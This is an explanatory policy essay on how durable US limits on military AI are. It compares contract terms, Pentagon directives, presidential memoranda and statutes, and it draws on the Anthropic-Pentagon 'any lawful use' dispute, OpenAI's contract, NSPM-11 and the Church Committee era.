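# Do limits on military AI survive a change of government?

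## What the limits are and who can undo them

Limits on military AI are rules that forbid armed forces and intelligence agencies from using artificial intelligence in particular ways, or allow those uses only under certain conditions. These rules, called use restrictions, apply to technology that a government already has, unlike export controls or safety standards for developers. In the United States, use restrictions appear in contracts with AI companies, policies of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), written instructions from the president and acts of Congress. A president can cancel some of them with a signature, while others remain in force until both houses of Congress vote to repeal them.

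### The two limits most in dispute

Most of the argument concerns two uses of AI, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapon systems. Domestic surveillance is the collection or analysis of information about people inside the country, above all its own citizens. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. In February 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to drop its limits on both uses. Its chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

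Amodei's example of surveillance starts with the detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that federal agencies can legally buy without a warrant. A single record, such as a phone's position on a Tuesday morning, reveals little. An AI system could match that phone to a browsing history, a home address and the other phones most often near it, and do the same for everyone in the data. Analysts could always do this for a few suspects, but doing it for everyone took too much work. Amodei argued that, to the extent such mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

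The limit on weapons concerns fully autonomous ones, such as a drone that classifies a passing lorry as hostile and fires without an operator confirming the choice. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons like those now in use in Ukraine, and allowed that fully autonomous ones may yet prove critical to national defence. He objected that today's models are too unreliable for the task and that proper guardrails do not exist. More reliable software would weaken the case for this limit, but not for the limit on mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values.

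By his account, the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", a term that lets the government use an AI system for anything the law permits. Such a contract sets no limits beyond the law, so any further limits have to come from rules the government makes for itself.

### Who writes each kind of rule, and who cancels it

A contract binds only its parties. The government can usually end one for its own convenience, without showing that the company did anything wrong. An agency that dislikes a term can also let the contract expire and buy from another company.

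Pentagon directives apply across the department. The best-known one in this field is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Under Department of Defense guidance, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides the policy in directives. Changes and cancellations go through an internal procedure set out in a staff guide, the Department of War's *Processing DoW Issuances*, and nobody outside the executive branch votes on them. According to a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, a new president can immediately direct agency heads to withdraw discretionary directives from an earlier administration.

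Executive orders and national security memoranda are written instructions from the president to the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), they stay in force when a president leaves office, but a successor can generally amend, repeal or replace them. For example, in April 1992 George H. W. Bush issued an order requiring federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, each within six weeks of his inauguration. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) cites this sequence as a reason to expect policies made by order to be less durable than laws.

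Passing or repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Some statutes have a sunset date, when they lapse unless Congress renews them. A spending ban is also law, but it is usually part of a funding act that covers a single year, so its opponents can end it just by keeping it out of the next act.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can cancel it | Steps | Would the public know? |
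|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company contract | The company and a government agency | Either party, within the terms; the government more easily | Amendment, termination or non-renewal | Often only if one side speaks up |
| Pentagon directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | The same officials, or the president through them | Internal drafting, review and signature | Usually, if the directive is unclassified; permissions to depart from it may stay hidden |
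| Presidential order or memorandum | The president | Any later president; Congress in some cases | One signature | Yes for executive orders; national security memoranda may stay secret for decades |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress and the president, or Congress alone over a veto | A bill through both houses; with a sunset, inaction is enough | Yes, though officials may keep their reading of it secret |
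| Spending ban | Congress and the president, in a funding law | The same, at the next funding law | Leaving the line out | Yes, unless it sits in a classified annex |

These forms depend on one another. On 5 June 2026 President Trump changed rules at several levels by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). One sentence rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Another gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may have the power to block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. A classified annex was to follow,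 so the published text is only part of the policy.

The White House did keep a ban on using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but other rules determine what is unauthorized or unlawful. If an agency may lawfully buy location records, the ban alone probably would not stop it from analyzing them with an AI model, which was Amodei's example. The memorandum also requires respect for civil liberties and privacy law, but its closing provisions give private persons no right to enforce it in court.

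Congress can write the substance of a presidential directive into law, which a president cannot revoke alone, or it can refuse to fund the directive. But the Congressional Research Service notes that when a president acts on powers that come directly from the Constitution, Congress may have no authority to alter or repeal the directive by legislation. This matters for the armed forces because command of the military is one of those powers.

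### The Church Committee and the first modern limits

Nearly all these forms were in use by the end of the 1970s, after a scandal over domestic spying. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists. The next month the Senate voted 82–4 to set up a select committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Over roughly sixteen months its staff interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

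The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reports that FBI headquarters had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters, and Army intelligence had kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. From 1947 to 1975, the National Security Agency and its predecessors obtained millions of private telegrams under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. That programme continued through five changes of president, from Truman to Ford, three of which also changed the party in the White House. The committee found that every administration from Roosevelt's to Nixon's had permitted, and sometimes encouraged, political intelligence-gathering.

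The Church Committee wanted new controls "by legislation". Its vice-chairman, the Republican John Tower, accepted that there had been excesses and that oversight had to grow, but warned Congress not to restrain the president's discretion more than necessary. The executive branch acted first. *President Gerald R. Ford's Executive Order 11905* (1976), signed two months before the committee reported, restricted what foreign intelligence agencies could collect about Americans' domestic activities and prohibited political assassination. Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, issued FBI guidelines that took effect in April and allowed a full domestic security investigation only on "specific and articulable facts" pointing to force or violence.

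In 1974, Congress attached conditions to spending on CIA covert operations. It created a permanent Senate intelligence committee in 1976 and, in 1978, passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required warrants from a special court.

Congress never passed the statutory charter for the FBI that the committee proposed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) explains that Congress did not act because Levi's guidelines already existed. The FBI was therefore left with rules that an attorney general could rewrite instead of a charter that only Congress could change. The 1978 act is still law, but later administrations changed both Ford's order and the guidelines. Jimmy Carter replaced the order with a stricter one in January 1978, Ronald Reagan replaced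 Carter's in 1981, and Reagan's attorney general, William French Smith, loosened the guidelines in March 1983.

### What it means for a limit to survive

A limit can survive a change of government in three ways, and each needs a separate test. It survives on paper if its text is still in force, in meaning if officials still interpret the text as they did when it was new, and in practice if they still obey it.

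The FBI's rules failed all three at one time or another. Smith's revision changed the text, lowering the threshold for a full investigation from "specific and articulable facts" to a "reasonable indication". The meaning of other rules had already shifted without any change to their text. In 1982 a Senate committee studied the guidelines for undercover operations that Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti had issued the year before, and complained that the FBI had internally defined terms such as "operation" and "public official" in ways that made them redundant, very narrow or inconsistent with other guidelines.

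The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recounts Operation Corkscrew, an undercover inquiry into case-fixing at Cleveland's municipal court that ran from 1977 to 1982 and led to no prosecution of judges. A House subcommittee concluded that the FBI had "either directly violated, ignored, or administratively construed" almost every principal safeguard. It found, among other things, that agents had started without reasonable suspicion and had given the review committee incomplete and misleading information. The FBI's own evaluators were more favorable in 1984 and credited the guidelines with better central control over undercover work. Neither body was neutral, which is a recurring problem in judging whether rules are followed in practice. It is harder to check whether agents obey a rule than whether the rule still exists, because the evidence of compliance is mostly in the agents'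 own files.

A rule's meaning can change with circumstances even when nobody reinterprets it. Ford defined "collection" to include analysis and storage, but only of information that was "non-publicly available". In 1976 that covered most of what a spy would want to know about a private citizen. Today one could argue that the same phrase excludes records on sale to any buyer.

### A new president, a new majority or a change of mind

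A change of government here means a new president or a new majority in Congress. A new president can revoke orders, memoranda and directives alone. If the president objects, a new majority can repeal a statute only by overriding a veto, but it can refuse to renew an expiring law, drop a spending ban from its own bills, or hold hearings to press the executive to act.

One example of that pressure comes from the early 1980s. Republicans won the Senate in 1980, and a Senate subcommittee held five hearings on the Levi guidelines in 1982 and 1983. The subcommittee recommended letting the FBI open domestic security investigations without a criminal basis. In the House, which Democrats still controlled, another subcommittee wanted a statute to tighten control of undercover work. Smith settled the domestic security standard by rewriting the guidelines himself.

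Policy can also change without a change of government. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" thirteen months into Trump's second term, when the administration was already using Anthropic's models. The demand is therefore evidence about how well contract terms hold, not about the effect of elections. A limit may also end long after a new government takes office. NSM-25 lasted more than sixteen months after Biden's presidency before it ended, so a check at the end of 2025 would have counted it as a survivor.

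### Why long life alone proves little

A limit may last only because it forbids little that anyone wanted to do. The rules still standing after fifty years may be the ones that restricted the government least, and counting them would then make limits in general look stronger than they are. A rule is a serious test of its legal form, such as an executive order or a statute, only if it forbids something the government wants to do. Ford's order contains both kinds of rule. It barred intelligence agencies from experimenting on people with drugs without their written and witnessed consent, a practice the CIA had already abandoned. It also restricted the gathering of information about Americans' domestic activities, which several agencies had been doing for years and could expect to want to do again.

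The same problem affects claims that a rule worked. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General wrote that the impact of the Levi guidelines was "readily apparent" in the FBI's case numbers, which fell by more than three-quarters, from 21,414 domestic security investigations in July 1973 to 4,868 in March 1976. But the guidelines took effect on 6 April 1976, after the drop. The FBI may have been preparing for rules it knew were coming. It may equally have cut back because of public exposure, in which case the guidelines formalized a change it had already made.

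Still, a rule that nobody challenges may be having an effect. Officials may have stopped proposing what it forbids because they knew they would be refused, and outsiders can't easily distinguish that from a lack of interest. Better evidence comes from cases where someone in government plainly wanted to break the rule and left a record, such as a request, a legal opinion or a demand to change the text. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, his company's two exceptions had not delayed the military's adoption of its models. If so, the time they lasted before the Pentagon objected is weak evidence of their strength. The limit on autonomous weapons will face a harder test once commanders have a model they trust to choose targets.

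## Contract terms between AI companies and the Pentagon

Anthropic's two restrictions survived a change of president before the Pentagon tried to remove them. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, the company's language model, in 2024 under Biden. The Pentagon kept using it under Trump with the restrictions in place, and in July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms broke down within months of the award, under the same administration.

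### The demand for "any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. While the limits were in force, a Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work.

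In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. This made the demand department policy, so an official who wanted to let Anthropic keep its two restrictions would have needed Hegseth to change his mind.

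Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording from December to early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

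Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including business that had nothing to do with defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

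### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one before Lin in San Francisco.

Lin's case concerned section 3252, a 2010 law covering the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 26 March she issued an injunction blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition and that Hegseth had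 no authority to impose the wider ban on contractors.

Most of the evidence of motive was in the government's own papers. Nobody in the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth had announced it. He cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim because the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government still worried that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

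The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

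Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that motive made no difference. Anthropic had argued that it cannot turn Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot be expected to keep using an old one forever. He accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

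Lin and the D.C. Circuit therefore disagree about why the Pentagon acted, although their rulings differ partly because they concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) noted on the day of the second ruling that Lin's was still in effect, which leaves Anthropic bound only by the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld.

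Neither case is over. The government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected a further appeal against the August decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warned of "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a confident forecast, but they suggest the September ruling may not be final.

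### What the rulings leave unprotected

Lin protected Anthropic from punishment for what it said, but she did not protect the clause. Her March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to another provider, and in August she wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Anthropic never argued otherwise. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that its lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the D.C. Circuit at a May hearing that the government can simply not buy a model that does not meet its needs. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the next contract can still permit "any lawful use".

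The D.C. Circuit's ruling goes further by allowing the Pentagon to treat a company's refusal of a contract term as a security risk in itself. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the 2018 law was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures against it, if they took full effect, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If the ruling stands, later defence secretaries of either party will have the same power over any vendor whose terms they dislike.

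A company's best protection may be that the government wants its product. In April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. This kind of leverage lasts only until a competitor offers an equally good product on easier terms.

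### Should a vendor set limits at all?

The Pentagon's main argument would apply even if Claude were perfectly reliable. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. Commanders also would not want to depend on the company's permission during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

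Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a vendor that supplies something the military depends on and "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

Anthropic replied that it had never claimed a veto. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The government's one example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that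 use. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Amodei based the restrictions on what the company knew about how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's argument is stronger for limits that Congress sets than for an "any lawful use" clause. Much of what the military may lawfully do depends on executive branch directives and legal opinions, which can change without a vote in Congress. Under the clause, the officials who use the system also write many of the rules for its use. Anthropic's position has a similar weakness, since its managers can rewrite a usage policy whenever they choose.

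### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting (Huamani, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*, 2026). OpenAI published excerpts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The first excerpt allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused. Further clauses deal with weapons and surveillance.

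Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09 by date (25 January 2023) for the requirement to test and verify autonomous systems before deployment. The original text on surveillance required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, several named statutes and Executive Order 12333, which Reagan issued in 1981. The text also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

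Critics replied that the safeguards mostly prohibited what was already illegal. Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had rushed the announcement, and on 2 March OpenAI published additional language. Under this language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

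The clause on purchased data is the most important of these additions. It covers the legally purchased records in Amodei's example of mass surveillance, so OpenAI obtained a limit stricter than existing law, at least on a natural reading. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the limit somewhat, because an analyst searching a large dataset for foreigners may incidentally collect a great deal about Americans.

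### Would the limits hold if the law changed?

OpenAI said that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that those standards would therefore still apply even if the government relaxed them. The published wording only partly supports this claim.

The weapons clause applies only where law or policy "requires" human control, and it attaches no date to that requirement. If a future defence secretary issued a new directive that no longer required human control of a certain class of drone, the clause would stop covering those drones, and the Pentagon could use the system to direct them without breaking its promise. The sentence on testing cites a directive by its date, so a court could well hold that the 2023 text continued to apply. But that sentence is about checking that a weapon works as intended, and does not itself require a human to choose the target.

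The references to surveillance law have the same problem. "1978" is part of the usual name of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has amended many times, and lawyers normally take the name to mean the act in its current form. Executive Order 12333 has also changed since 1981. The March language is more likely to survive a change in law because it describes the forbidden conduct directly. If Congress or a president later authorized that conduct, the prohibition could still stand as a promise between the parties. The Pentagon would argue from its opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", that the limit had changed with the law. OpenAI would answer that the sentence about purchased data makes no sense if it forbids only what is illegal. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, so another clause may fix the law as it stood at signing. Without such a clause,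 the claim is plausible for purchased data and testing, but weak for human control of weapons.

### How the government ends or changes a contract

The government can terminate a contract for convenience, even if its clauses are perfectly drafted. Under the standard terms for federal purchases, the contracting officer only has to determine that termination is in the government's interest. The contractor recovers its costs and a fair profit on work already done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a builder of army housing argued that its contract had no termination-for-convenience clause. The Court of Claims read one into the contract because procurement regulations required it. A contractor can recover more by proving that the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion, but judges rarely find that it did.

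Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction", a type of prototype agreement that is exempt from most procurement rules. The parties to these agreements negotiate termination rights, and the government usually insists on a right to terminate.

Changing a term is harder than ending the contract. Many federal contracts let the government order changes within the general scope of the work, which the contractor must carry out for an adjusted price. But under the standard terms for commercial products, both sides must agree to changes in writing. Under those terms, the Pentagon probably could not have removed Anthropic's restrictions on its own, but it could instead make their removal a condition of further business, as it did with GenAI.mil.

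A new law or regulation could also prevent the government from keeping its promise. The sovereign acts doctrine separates the government's role as a contracting party from its role as a lawmaker. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant had bought silk from the Army, and a wartime embargo on rail freight delayed its delivery while the price fell. The Supreme Court refused him compensation because the embargo was a "public and general" act, and a private seller would not have been liable for it either.

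*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) limited that defence. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators wanted healthy savings banks to take over failing ones, so they promised buyers that an accounting item called goodwill would count towards their legally required capital. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted the practice. Three savings institutions fell short of the new requirements, and regulators seized two of them. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract by seven votes to two, though no single opinion had a majority on all the reasoning. Justice David Souter, writing for a plurality, reasoned that the government had promised to bear the cost if the law changed, which left Congress free to change it.

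OpenAI has a decent argument under *Winstar* if its contract does hold the Pentagon to the 2023 rules. The Pentagon could say that a new weapons directive is a general act of policy. OpenAI could reply that the parties foresaw such a change and agreed in advance who would bear the risk. But if OpenAI won, it would normally receive money, because the courts that hear contract claims against the federal government do not generally order it to perform. The savings banks in *Winstar* could show large losses, but OpenAI would have trouble showing any if the Pentagon paid its bills and used the model for something the contract forbade. If that use were surveillance, the harm would fall on the people being watched, who are not parties to the contract.

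OpenAI has said it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. Termination is a stronger threat than a claim for damages if the company finds out about the breach and the contract lets it leave. Standard federal terms require a contractor to keep working during a dispute. After the Anthropic case, a company that tried to withdraw would also have to consider the risk of a designation.

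### NSPM-11 and control by vendors

On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump wrote the Pentagon's side of the argument into NSPM-11. Section 2(c) bans vendor control of military AI, and section 3(b) requires agencies to drop companies that "repeatedly" violate the memorandum's policies, where the law permits. The law will usually permit this because termination for convenience is widely available. The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal is not enough, and a waiver can further delay dropping a company.

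Read literally, section 2(c) concerns what a company is able to do. Anthropic's restrictions would arguably have complied, because they gave the company no way to interrupt anything. OpenAI's arrangement looks more exposed. OpenAI said it would run its models in the cloud, keep full control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. Unlike a contract term, a software filter can block a use by rejecting the request. Such safeguards are also the most likely to work when an agency ignores the contract, so a literal reading of section 2(c) would remove the better protection first. Officials might read the section even more broadly. The D.C. Circuit treated training new versions as a form of control over the product, and by that reasoning almost any developer has the power that section 2(c) forbids.

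The next president could cancel NSPM-11 with a signature, but that would not change contracts already signed. Their "any lawful use" terms would stay until the parties amended them or the contracts expired. A president who wanted stricter limits could have the Pentagon offer them in new contracts, and a later president could stop offering them. Contract terms easily survive a change of government as long as the people in office are content with them.

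### Companies change their minds too

Google's history with the military shows that a company can weaken its own limits. In 2017 it began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

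That same month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google: our principles* (2018). It listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". He said Google would continue to work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Because the pledge was a corporate policy and not a contract term, no customer or employee could enforce it in court.

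Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue lasted more than six years, through all of Biden's presidency. On 4 February 2025, fifteen days after Trump returned to office, Google published revised principles without the list. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The election may not have caused the revision, since competitors were already relaxing their own restrictions. OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, while Biden was president, and Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers. In July 2025 Google won a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million,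 the same ceiling as Anthropic's. Google's Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil when the platform opened that December.

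## Presidential orders and memoranda

A president cancels a predecessor's order by signing a new one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, the Constitution sets no procedure for issuing presidential directives or withdrawing them. An agency repealing an ordinary regulation normally has to publish its proposal, take public comments and defend the result in court if someone sues. The president can repeal an order without a proposal or a hearing. Courts cannot review executive orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs regulations. *Between Two Fires*, a working paper on how presidents alter earlier orders, adds that opponents have trouble establishing standing to sue.

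Most of the work on an order happens inside the executive branch. Political scientist Sharece Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* describes archival research by Andrew Rudalevige, who found that drafting an order can involve long negotiations between the White House and several agencies. Revoking an order should take less negotiation than rewriting it, because officials only have to agree to drop the old text.

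Presidents publish executive orders in the *Federal Register*, so the public learns of a formal revocation. They can keep national security memoranda secret, along with any document that cancels one. A published order may also stop binding anyone without public notice. In December 2007 Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who had read classified opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told the Senate that the office thought a president could depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. On that view, the president has modified or waived the order rather than violated it. Whitehouse was worried about Executive Order 12333, which then contained the main protection for Americans abroad against surveillance by their own government. If the office was right, the published order could remain unchanged for years after the president had stopped following it.

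### Executive Order 14110 and NSM-25

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It dealt mainly with civilian matters, such as requiring companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. For the armed forces and intelligence agencies, its main effect was to commission a separate memorandum, NSM-25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Trump to office. NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), told agencies to adopt AI with "responsible speed" while protecting civil liberties, privacy and safety.

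The specific limits were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited nine uses of AI. It also listed "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or tracking people in real time by their faces or other biometrics. Agencies could use AI in these ways only after assessing the risks, testing the system in realistic conditions and training its operators. For autonomous weapons, the framework referred agencies to Directive 3000.09.

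The framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive the safety practices for a particular system for up to a year at a time, according to the copy in *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules. The officer could not waive the nine prohibitions. Agencies had to compile a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, and department heads had to publish the number of waivers. A committee of deputy cabinet officials could update the framework, so even the list of prohibited uses could change without a new memorandum from the president.

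Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The same order cancelled 77 other Biden orders and memoranda, but not NSM-25. Biden had issued NSM-25 as a separate directive, so it did not lapse when Trump revoked the order that had called for it. Trump did tell his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind.

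NSM-25 nevertheless stayed in force for more than sixteen months. The framework gave agencies 180 days to begin following the practices for high-impact uses, and that deadline fell on 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's term. Officials therefore had to carry out Biden's rules under an administration that had already marked those rules for review. The fact that the text stayed in force during this period is poor evidence that agencies obeyed it.

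Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order in January 2026, also while the framework was in force. The two could coexist because the framework was policy and probably prohibited some lawful uses. Once a company had accepted the Pentagon's clause, the framework was the main remaining obstacle to those uses.

### What NSPM-11 removed and what it kept

On 5 June 2026, Trump cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that covers the framework and its nine prohibitions. The table compares those prohibitions with the White House's published text of NSPM-11. It also includes surveillance, where NSPM-11 has an express ban.

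| Use of AI | Framework under NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | Prohibition | General duty to respect civil liberties |
| Suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Prohibition, where unlawful | Ban on using AI to "censor free speech"; no mention of lawyers |
| Disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion or similar traits | Prohibition, where unlawful | General duty to follow the law |
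| Inferring a person's emotional state | Prohibition, unless for a lawful and justified reason | No specific rule |
| Inferring religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometrics alone | Prohibition | No specific rule |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Prohibition without rigorous testing and trained human oversight | General duty to test systems and keep them controllable |
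| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status | Prohibition | No specific rule |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Prohibition without a clear warning to readers | No specific rule |
| Removing the human from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons | Prohibition | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | No separate prohibition | Ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |

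Two of the nine prohibitions applied only to unlawful conduct, so removing them changed little about what agencies may do. Removing the bans on inferring someone's religion from a face scan and on letting software make the final decision in an asylum case mattered more, because those bans applied whether or not the practice was already illegal. Congress wrote a statement of policy favouring human control of nuclear weapons into the defence act of December 2024, and that statement remains. It is a weaker safeguard than a prohibition, but a president cannot rescind it alone.

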